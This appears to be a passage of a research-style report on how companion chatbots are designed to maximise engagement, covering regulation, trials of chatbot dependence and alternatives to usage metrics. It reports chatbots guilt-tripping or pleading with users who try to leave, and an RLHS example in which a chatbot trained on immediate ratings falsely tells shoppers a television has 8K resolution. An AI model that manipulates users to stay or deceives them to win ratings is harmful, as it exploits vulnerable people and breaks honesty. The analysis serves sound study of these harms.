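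Character.AI showed a standard pop-up message to people who tried to delete their accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes it in full. The message asked whether the user was sure and warned that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together", along with their characters, chats and likes. A warning that deletion is permanent is useful to anyone who has spent a year writing stories there. But the mention of shared love adds no information, and it isn't clear who "we" are, since no character is speaking. One user called the message "weirdly manipulative".

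Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, told UBC News in *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* that deliberate design decisions by some companies are contributing to addiction. The wording of this message supports his point about design. It doesn't show how many people kept their accounts because of the message, or whether they ever opened the app again, which matters because an unused account adds nothing to retention.

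### What the laws regulate

A law against this conduct could ban a goal (such as training a chatbot to prolong sessions), ban a tactic (such as making users feel guilty as they leave), or limit a measured outcome. The choice determines what regulators have to prove and which companies they would catch first. They would catch Chai before PolyBuzz under a ban on the goal, because Chai has published its aim, but would catch PolyBuzz first under a ban on the tactic.

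China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Article 19 requires providers to give users a convenient way to exit (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*). Because this requirement applies to a specific product feature, an inspector can check it by opening the app and trying to leave.

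The December 2025 draft was more specific about leaving, requiring providers to stop the service promptly when a user asked to exit by pressing a button or typing a keyword, according to 智通財經's *Notice of the State Internet Information Office seeking public comments* (2025). If "I'm heading off now" counts as such a request, then replying "before you go" breaks the rule, and nobody has to decide whether the reply was manipulative.

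An inspector could prove a breach by using test accounts to repeat the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. At Chai's rate, 20 goodbyes would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one manipulative reply. Rarer manipulation would take more goodbyes to detect. Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, but its true rate could still be up to about 1.5%.

The draft also required a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use and barred emotional companion services from trapping users through design, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The two-hour rule depends on measured use, but it only requires a reminder and doesn't limit total use, so someone who talks to a chatbot for 110 minutes four times a day would never see one. The ban on trapping users comes closer to regulating what the service is designed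 to achieve. It is harder to enforce, because a provider can blame a clingy reply on the user who wrote the character. To rebut that claim, a regulator would need the company's instructions to the model, its reward definitions and the criteria it used in A/B tests.

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that remember earlier sessions to personalise engagement, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, concludes that a system's function, not its marketing label, decides whether the laws cover it. But both laws exempt systems marketed for efficiency or technical help, so marketing must matter to some extent.

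New York's law defines the products it covers partly by whether they ask unprompted emotional questions, which is close to an engagement tactic. The law doesn't forbid these questions. A company could presumably avoid coverage by removing them, even if its characters still begged users to stay.

辛 (2026) compares both state laws with the Chinese draft in *价值嵌入与程序防御*. According to 辛, American law lets users decide how close they get to a chatbot and relies on procedural safeguards against extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm, while China wants certain values built into the product. It is fairly easy to prove whether a company has a required procedure and follows it. But a company could do both while its chatbot still answers every goodbye with "You're leaving already?"

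The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices in general. In 2019 it sued the owner of the dating service Match.com over advertisements that used fake love interests to sell subscriptions. The company later became subject to a permanent order that, according to Chen and Hiniker, restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. The case concerned a tactic that could be tested by checking whether the love interests were real. Some companion messages would allow a similar test. For example, if a chatbot says it has one more thing to tell the user and the model has nothing in particular to add, the statement is arguably false.

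De Freitas and colleagues cite an FTC staff report's broader description of dark patterns as "obscuring, subverting, or impairing consumer autonomy". Their experiments would be useful evidence here, because most people who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

Researchers are also building tests that a regulator could run on many apps. *CompanionSafe* (2026) assesses whole conversations, including one in which a Gemini model passes because it respects the user's wish to leave, hands over a receipt without delay and uses no coercive language. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) provides a checklist that covers cliffhangers, unfinished threads that invite another visit, and attempts to make users feel guilty for being away. It makes an exception when the user has explicitly asked for a companion or a chatty friend. The exception is sensible for a general assistant, but nearly everyone on a companion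 app has asked for a companion, so it could excuse most of what the audit found.

A rule about outcomes would avoid these arguments over wording. A regulator could measure the share of users who leave within a minute of saying goodbye, and compare it with the share in a randomly chosen group who get a plain farewell. The regulator would need the company's logs and the power to order the experiment.

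## Studies that measured dependence on chatbots

Researchers without access to a company's logs can recruit volunteers, assign each a chatbot, and measure how they fare. These trials are the best evidence on whether heavy use indicates benefit, harm or neither.

### Assigned use and chosen use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Seven of the eleven authors worked at MIT and four at OpenAI. The team randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

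The assigned conditions had no significant effects, according to the abstract as revised in October 2025. But participants who chose to talk for longer than five minutes tended to be lonelier, socialise less and score higher on dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, put the coefficients for these associations at 0.03 to 0.06 in size and describe them as small.

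Because participants chose how long to talk, the association could have several explanations. Suppose half the participants talk for 15 minutes a day and score 60 out of 100 for loneliness, while the other half talk for 5 minutes and score 40. The table shows how lonely each half would have been without the chatbot, under three assumptions about its effect.

| Effect of each daily minute on loneliness | Heavy users without the chatbot | Light users without the chatbot |
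|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 0.5 points | 67.5 | 42.5 |
| None | 60 | 40 |
| Raises it by 2 points | 30 | 30 |

All three rows produce the same scores of 60 and 40. In the first row, the chatbot helps everyone and helps heavy users most, but they are still the loneliest at the end. Measuring loneliness beforehand would rule out some of these possibilities. It wouldn't account for a breakup in the second week that makes someone lonelier and also leads them to talk to the chatbot more.

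Every group used ChatGPT, so the lack of significant effects from the assigned conditions doesn't show that the chatbot is harmless. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so it's unclear whether ChatGPT caused either change.

In a trial at Princeton, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after one week and after two, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had disappeared by day 21.

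The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The results make a large effect from ten minutes a day unlikely, whether good or bad, but the trial could easily have missed a modest one.

Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on the 18-item scale that measured their social health. A company that asked users whether its companion had helped their social lives might therefore get the most favourable answers from those who saw it as most humanlike.

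Four weeks after the trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the Replika group, 22% had kept using the chatbot after the trial ended, and six people were still using it by then. In the word-game group, 62% had kept playing, and 26 people were still playing. The games retained far more people, though neither activity had detectably changed people's social lives.

### Liking and wanting

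Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave the twentieth cigarette of the day more than the first and enjoy it less. Return visits are evidence of wanting, so a company that treats them as evidence of liking or benefit is assuming that users like, or benefit from, what they want.

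Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, which included expressing emotion, claiming to have had experiences, gradually disclosing things about itself and showing interest in the person. To do so, they trained a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to this behaviour. If $h$ is the activation that the model, Llama-3.1-70B, would normally compute and $v$ is the vector, the altered model uses

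$$h' = h + \lambda v.$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the model warmer and more personal, a negative $\lambda$ makes it colder and more formal, and zero leaves it unchanged. Changing the activations has an advantage over written instructions because a participant can't easily undo the change by talking to the model.

The researchers assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of $\lambda$ between −1 and 1. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

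The table compares everyone who had a relationship-seeking model (positive $\lambda$) with everyone who had a relationship-avoiding one (negative $\lambda$). The first seven rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
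| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. If both trends continued in a straight line, the gap would close after about six weeks. Most companies train on people's preferences within single conversations, so they would overestimate how much users will enjoy a relationship-seeking chatbot later.

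Kirk and colleagues used sadness at the end of conversations as their main sign of wanting. This sadness rose over the month, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking models, while participants felt less and less understood. This is the separation of liking from wanting that the researchers were looking for. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can feel sad that something is ending even if they have stopped enjoying it, so the rise may not reflect increased wanting.

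Sadness is also an indirect measure of the drive to seek something out. Participants had a conversation scheduled every weekday, so the number of visits didn't measure how often they would have chosen to come back. The one behavioural measure was whether participants spent extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot. As many as 44% did, and they had reported much more sadness than the rest. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the month-long or single-conversation study. How often people said goodbye did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models.

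A month with a relationship-seeking model made people more inclined to seek AI companionship, but any average effect on their emotional health was tiny (95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations). People felt slightly better right after talking to such a model, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over time.

Engagement and attachment both peaked at a $\lambda$ of about 0.5, and people found the most intense version off-putting. The median model released in 2025 behaved like the test model at about 0.28, according to the researchers' comparison of 100 models, and models had been getting warmer each year. A company that made its chatbot a little warmer with each release and kept whatever raised engagement would have reason to stop near 0.5, where users' attachment is also highest.

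People assigned to discuss emotional topics came to rely on the chatbot more than those assigned to discuss policy, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth. They also ended the month in slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, equivalent to a move from the 50th percentile to the 48th. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed emotions were no worse off and those who discussed policy were better off. This comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that the emotional group did worse because they missed a more useful conversation, rather than because talking about emotions harmed them.

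### How many people separated the two

Averages can hide differences between people, so Kirk and colleagues also classified each participant by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers say that the 23% of people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less show signals of dependency formation. That figure alone is weak evidence. Wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so if the two changes were unrelated, about 28% would show both by chance. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting tended to move together.

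The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as the number needed to harm, meaning how many people must have a relationship-seeking model for one more person to show the pattern. If $p_1$ is the share with the pattern among people given a relationship-seeking model, and $p_0$ is the share among people given a relationship-avoiding one,

$$\mathrm{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

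The pattern appeared in one additional person for every 23, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, as users of companion apps typically do, it appeared in one additional person for every 11, a difference of about 9 points. These differences would matter for a product with millions of users if the pattern leads to real dependence, but four weeks was too short to find out whether it does.

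### Usage and improvement in health chatbots

When a chatbot is meant to solve a particular problem, researchers can check whether people who use it more have less of the problem. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) did this for healthy eating in *When LLMs Can't Help*. For seven weeks, 81 people recorded their meals and discussed them with one of three chatbots. The basic version gave scripted feedback on their food diaries. Another used a language model to vary the wording of the feedback, and the full version also offered counselling on problems such as eating under stress.

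People with the full version used it on 4.9 days in the first week and 5.1 in the last, while people with the basic version went from 5.3 days to 4.4. This difference in trend was statistically significant, but differences in the number of messages and conversations were not. Neither version with a language model had a significant effect on positive or negative mood, or brought people closer to their dietary goals than the basic version did.

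A company that tracked days of use could have recorded the counselling as a success, but the gain may have come from its schedule. The full version offered counselling every Friday, and as people's interest faded, that weekly prompt alone could have sustained about one day of use a week. The gain may also be due to chance. The researchers made 33 comparisons across diet, mood and usage, and two were significant at the usual 5% threshold, where one or two would be expected even if the versions were equally good. Li and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient to show a benefit, though with fewer than 30 people in each group they could have missed a small one.

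*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result from a pilot of Ash, a chatbot trained for mental health support. Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, collected the data and employs some of the authors. The study followed 299 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, which are large changes.

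The study had no control group, however. People could join only if their symptoms were above a threshold, and people tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad, so many would have improved anyway. Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement exceeds what control groups in other trials typically show. But those trials recruited different people in different ways, and this study kept only participants who completed at least one later assessment.

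Hull and colleagues sorted participants by how their symptoms changed and classed 57% as non-responding, 37% as improving and 6% as rapidly improving. Within the improving and rapidly improving groups, participants who engaged more had larger falls in depression and anxiety. But those groups included only people who got better. For engagement to serve as a measure of benefit, the link would have to hold among all users, including the majority who did not respond.

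Improvement could also cause engagement. Depression makes it harder to do things, so people who are recovering may find it easier to open an app and write. Or people may have continued because the first conversations helped them, as defenders of retention would expect. In that case usage does indicate benefit, even though using the app more wouldn't have helped the people who stopped.

The later results give less support for counting return visits. Participants sent an average of 82 messages a week during the first six weeks, but only 35% used Ash at all between six months and a year. Yet at twelve months, depression was still 0.98 standard deviations below its starting level. If Ash caused the improvement, most people kept the benefit after they stopped using it. If they recovered for other reasons, their leaving is weak evidence for or against Ash. In both cases, a day-365 retention figure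 would make the product look like a failure.

### Surveys and posts by companion users

The people in these trials mostly used chatbots for five or ten minutes a day because researchers had asked them to. Researchers have to observe use they didn't assign to learn about people who seek out companion chatbots and may talk to them for hours.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) examines users of character chatbots. An earlier version, *The Rise of AI Companions*, describes a survey of 1,131 users, 244 of whom also donated 4,363 chat sessions. People with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to the chatbots for companionship. Using them for companionship was associated with lower well-being, especially among people who used them intensively, disclosed a lot about themselves and had little support from other people.

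The widower from the earlier examples would fit this description whether or not his chatbot had harmed him. He has lost the person he talked to most, which could explain his low well-being, small network and long conversations. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) presents the result as a possible effect of the chatbots. The association could also arise because lonely people choose companion chatbots, or both could be true. But it does rule out the inference that intensive users must be doing well because they keep coming back.

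The survey also shows how hard it is to find out what people use a chatbot for. Just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason, PhillyVoice reports, but half described the chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Users could choose only one main reason, so someone who started for fun and became attached might still choose entertainment. In more than 80% of the transcripts, users sought emotional and social support, though people willing to donate their chats may differ from other users.

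Comparing people before and after they start using a companion removes some of these problems. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this with years of Reddit posts. They matched companion users with similar people who didn't use one, then compared how the two groups' language changed. If $\bar y$ is the average of some measure, such as how often people express grief, the estimated effect is

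$$\left(\bar y^{\text{after}}_{\text{users}} - \bar y^{\text{before}}_{\text{users}}\right) - \left(\bar y^{\text{after}}_{\text{matched}} - \bar y^{\text{before}}_{\text{matched}}\right).$$

If grief appears in 2% of both groups' posts beforehand, and afterwards in 5% of users' posts and 3% of the others' posts, the estimate is 2 percentage points. The subtraction removes stable differences between the groups and anything that changed for everyone, such as a pandemic.

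Yuan and colleagues found mixed effects, including more expression of grief among companion users, which may be good for them. The method assumes that users and the matched non-users would have changed alike without the chatbot, which is especially doubtful for grief. If a widower started using a companion the month after his wife died, his posts would have changed that month anyway. Matching him with someone who used to write similar posts doesn't correct for this unless that person was also bereaved at the same time.

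PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which talking to Replika reduced loneliness, but Guingrich and Graziano found no such advantage for Replika over word games. A chatbot may well relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely a person is a month later, which would fit the short-lived improvement in mood that Kirk and colleagues measured. If so, a test at the end of a conversation would show a benefit that a trial lasting several weeks might not.

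### Whether it is addiction

Shen and colleagues describe three types of chatbot addiction, based on 334 Reddit posts. Such posts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, since people describe in their own words what they tried and how their chatbot use had harmed them. The posts can't show how common the problem is, because people who use a chatbot without difficulty have little reason to post about it. They also don't show whether the chatbot caused people's problems or whether people turned to it because of problems they already had.

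The trials offer only limited support for the idea of a distinct addiction to chatbots. A larger dose of an addictive substance usually produces stronger dependence, but the most relationship-seeking version in Kirk and colleagues' trial put people off. People with addictions also continue despite harm, whereas the average participant in that trial suffered no measurable harm from the relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues think their results may be better described as displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces healthier activities. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, summarised by Guingrich and Graziano, people encouraged to use chatbots for social and emotional purposes became more attached to them but not more dependent. Replika was also less habit-forming than Wordle, a word game that few people consider a public health threat.

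A person who is attached to a chatbot but not addicted to it can still be dependent on it if they lose friendships they wanted to keep. None of these trials lasted long enough to observe that, and ten minutes of use a day leaves plenty of time for friends.

The trials would also probably have missed a severe problem that affects few people. Suppose that one user in 200 becomes seriously dependent. There is a 68% chance that none of the 78 people who completed the Princeton trial with Replika would be such a user. A trial as large as Kirk and colleagues' would include about ten, but if each of them lost a full standard deviation of emotional health, the average would fall by only 0.005 standard deviations, a tenth of the smallest effect that the trial's confidence interval could exclude. Yet at the same rate, five million of a billion weekly users would be seriously dependent.

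Researchers could learn more about heavy users by paying some of them to cut down. Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less, which avoids the ethical problem of assigning anyone to hours of use a day. For chatbots, researchers could recruit people who talk to a companion for more than an hour a day and pay a randomly chosen half to stay under 15 minutes a day for two months. They would measure loneliness, sleep and time with other people, and continue for some months after the payments ended.

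If the people who cut down did better, the heavy use had been harming them. If they did worse, the companion had been helping, and a company would have some justification for counting their visits as a success. If their well-being didn't change but they soon returned to an hour a day, they would resemble the participants who wanted a chatbot that did them no measurable good. Losing a companion can itself be distressing, so the researchers would need to support participants throughout, and a dip in well-being in the first week might not mean that the companion had been helping.

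## Signals proposed in place of usage

Paying heavy users to cut down for two months would show whether a product had been harming them, but a company can't repeat that experiment for every release. Meta, for example, replaced its character chatbot every three to six weeks. A practical substitute for usage has to be available quickly and track users' well-being closely enough that raising it benefits them.

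### Surveys after use

The simplest substitute is to ask people. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already asking users about individual items, for instance whether a post was worth their time. Platforms, including YouTube and Kuaishou, then train models to predict how other users would answer, and add the predictions to the ranking. Platforms choose whom to ask at random, whereas a small fraction of users leaves most of the likes and comments.

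One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explain only 4% of the variation. They can still be useful, because a recommender picks from many candidates. If predicted and real answers are roughly normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 100 posts is about 2.5 standard deviations above average in predicted answer, and about 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 standard deviations above average in the real one. Twitter's ranking raised the anger in people's feeds by about the same amount.

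The wording of a survey question strongly affects the answers. Users rarely rate anything below four out of five, and "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so YouTube once offered a scale with four positive options out of five. People also answer differently when a platform asks whether a post makes them angry than when it asks whether the post would make people angry.

Cunningham and colleagues write that a company's staff can try out wordings of a question until they find an innocuous one that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company could use the same method to find a question whose answers match watch time.

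In a 15-day test at Facebook, adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. The small rise in seven-day retention at Kuaishou has since provided some public evidence.

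Platforms also survey people about their whole experience. The results are closer to a history-level reward but much harder to change. After Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", the company surveyed 100,000 people and compared those with the new ranking to a group that had kept the old one for six months. It found no difference in general well-being, even though improving well-being was the stated reason for the switch. If each group had 50,000 people, the survey could have detected an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. Both this survey and Kirk and colleagues' trial would still have missed severe harm to one user in 200.

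Survey questions about specific problems work better than questions about general well-being. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but that raising general well-being was quite difficult. A companion app could similarly ask whether people had stayed up later than they meant to. But any survey right after a conversation has the same weakness as a thumbs-up, because people can't yet know whether the advice was good.

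### Ratings once the consequences are known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating later. Its main example is a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution. If a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper will be pleased and may give the chatbot five stars before the television arrives.

Let $U(s)$ be the value of the purchase if the world is in state $s$. Liang and colleagues distinguish two averages of it:

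$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)].$$

Here $b$ is what the shopper believes after the conversation, and $P$ is a prediction that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told them. Suppose a television has a 20% chance of being suitable, and buying it is worth 1 if it is and −1 if it isn't. A chatbot that convinces the shopper that the chance is 90% raises the foresight value from −0.6 to 0.8. The hindsight value stays at −0.6, so a chatbot rewarded on hindsight value gains nothing by misleading the shopper.

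Waiting for real outcomes takes time, and letting people act on bad advice to collect data would be unethical, so the researchers simulated the consequences. A small language model played the shop assistant and could see the features of three products. A larger one played the shopper, asked questions and chose a product or none. The shopper then learned whether the product met the requirement and picked the better of two such interactions. The researchers trained the assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons. For the standard method, the simulated shopper made the comparison before learning the outcome.

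Each decision scored 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product was unsuitable. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. During training on immediate ratings, the ratings rose steadily while this score fell below zero.

The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase was suitable.

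| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used the first row would have found the two assistants about equally good.

This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, at least when the outcome is easy to check. These people had one explicit requirement and learned within minutes whether they had met it. People who bought nothing learned nothing further, so an assistant that talked someone out of a good television would not have received a bad rating for it. The same problem applies to larger decisions, since someone who leaves a job because a chatbot persuaded them to never finds out what staying would have been like.

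Simulation also gets harder as the stakes rise. To rate a night's conversation with the widower, a simulator would have to predict how well he will be sleeping a month later. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes do little damage because the chatbot can't influence them. This removes the incentive to deceive the user, but training may still favour whatever advice the simulator overrates, as with Meta's overfitted reward models. The researchers acknowledge that more complicated situations will need simulations that adapt to the person and change over time.

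### Goals stated in advance

People can also say what they want before they start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let users of a film recommender type requests such as "Never recommend me war movies". If $u$ is the user, $i$ the film and $r$ the request, the film's score is

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r).$$

The sum is an ordinary engagement ranking that weights each predicted reaction $f_k$ by $w_k$. The added term $v$ estimates how satisfied the user would be with the film, given the request.

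A language model can judge this well, but judging every item for every request would take too much computation when there are billions of items. The researchers used a language model to judge 220,000 simulated examples, then trained a faster model to imitate it. The faster model turns the request and each film into lists of numbers and multiplies the lists together. It can process the films beforehand, so each new request needs only one language model computation.

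Nineteen users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with this system and eight with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On seven-point scales, they rated the ease of expressing their preferences at 6.2 with written requests and 3.2 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 with and 4.9 without. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with written requests and 14% with filters alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

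The study is small and its participants were film enthusiasts. The researchers also set the control weight at 0.995, so the requests determined nearly the whole ranking. The result gives little evidence about how to balance requests against engagement, which was one of the system's main purposes. Marking a film as interesting also doesn't mean watching it. Someone may ask for documentaries all week and then watch celebrity gossip on another app, as in Anwar and colleagues' model.

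A company can weaken stated goals without refusing any of them, by making the control hard to find. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the option on. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% of people left them hidden. By choosing the default, a company can make almost any level of demand look like the users' own choice.

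For a chatbot, the stated goal could be about how much the person uses it. A user might say on Sunday that they want to practise Spanish with it for 20 minutes a day, and the company would reward the chatbot for each week the user met that goal. The chatbot would then have a reason to talk people into goals they were going to meet anyway, so the company would have to collect the goals outside the chat.

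Such goals can change how people behave. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) reports that people who received goal reminders on Facebook made a median of 29.4 visits a day before the reminders started and 9.8 after they ended. Taking part in a study may have caused some of this drop.

### Long-run holdouts

A holdout is a randomly chosen group of users whom a company keeps on a different version of its product for months or years. It lets the company see effects that appear too slowly for an ordinary A/B test to detect.

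Google used such experiments to study ad blindness, people's growing tendency to ignore advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain why running a test for longer isn't enough. Showing more advertisements changes the number of clicks at once, and this immediate effect varies with the season and other changes to the site. The slow change in people's habits is much smaller, so it can't be distinguished from that variation.

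Their solution was to compare people who see the same page today but saw different ones before. One group gets extra advertisements every day for about three months. A second group, chosen anew each day from people who normally see the usual number, gets them for that day only. Suppose the first group clicks on 9 advertisements in 100 and the second on 10. Both groups see equally crowded pages, so the gap must come from what the first group has learned. The company can also give everyone the same page after the test ends and measure any difference that remains.

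Hohnhold and colleagues found that people learned to click less after seeing poor advertisements and more after seeing good ones. Google then cut the number of advertisements in mobile search by about half over two years, although a short test would have favoured showing more. The researchers say the cut was good for both users and the business.

Facebook tested sending fewer notifications for a year, using both a holdout and a survey. Usage fell and then recovered. According to *Analytics at Meta*, the notifications worth keeping were those the company predicted users would rate five out of five. The people who gain most from fewer notifications may be a minority. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who reported problematic use received 27.4% more notifications than others, though this may simply be because they had more activity on Facebook.

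Reversals like Facebook's seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from 15 online platforms. They largely agreed that short and long tests usually show effects in the same direction, and thought the exceptions were concentrated in a few areas, including pricing, aggressive selling in games, and changes to the quality of content. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality rules from a test group's feed, mainly rules against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. The group was more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

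Even when the direction is right, a short test can miss most of the effect. Participants said that when a social network changes its ranking, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If it grows along an exponential curve, the share visible after $t$ days is

$$1 - 2^{-t/30},$$

which is 15% after a week and 88% after three months. Meta's chatbot tests lasted a week. Sigerson and colleagues say that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, but their evidence comes from other products.

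A holdout extends the measurement but doesn't change what the company measures, so the widower would still count as a success if the company looked only at usage. A holdout is an alternative to usage only if the company also asks people in both groups how they are, including those who have left.

### The surrogate index

Companies that can't wait could try to predict the late outcome from early ones. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into a single forecast. The method has two steps:

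1. In past data, estimate how the late outcome $Y$ depends on the early measures $S$ and on background characteristics $X$. The forecast is $\mu(S,X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S,X]$.
2. Run a short experiment, calculate the forecast for everyone in it, and compare the averages of the two groups.

"The Surrogate Index" combines short-term outcomes to estimate a treatment's long-term effect. In data from a Californian job training programme, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than when the effect was estimated directly from the nine-year data.

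The key assumption is that once we know the early measures, knowing which version a person had tells us nothing more about the late outcome. If $A$ is the version,

$$Y \perp A \mid S, X.$$

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further conditions. The experiment must assign versions fairly, and early measures must predict the late outcome the same way in the experiment as in the past data.

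Suppose a company runs a chatbot that teaches Spanish and wants to know how many learners will pass a speaking test in six months. In its past data, 60% of people who finished at least five lessons in the first week later passed, compared with 20% of the others. A new version gives more hints, so more people finish five lessons.

| Lessons in the first week | Share of learners, old version | Share of learners, new version | Pass rate in past data | True pass rate, new version |
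|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 30% | 50% | 60% | 44% |
| Fewer | 70% | 50% | 20% | 16% |

The old version had an overall pass rate of 32%. The index predicts 40% for the new one, but the true rate is 30%, because people who rely on hints learn less from each lesson. The assumption fails because a finished lesson no longer indicates as much learning as it did in the past data.

The forecast can be wrong even if the hints do no harm. Perhaps keen learners both finish more lessons and pass the test, and the lessons themselves make little difference. Getting everyone else to finish five lessons would then leave the pass rate at 32%. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes like keenness lead to overestimates, and that a change can raise short-term engagement while lowering long-term retention.

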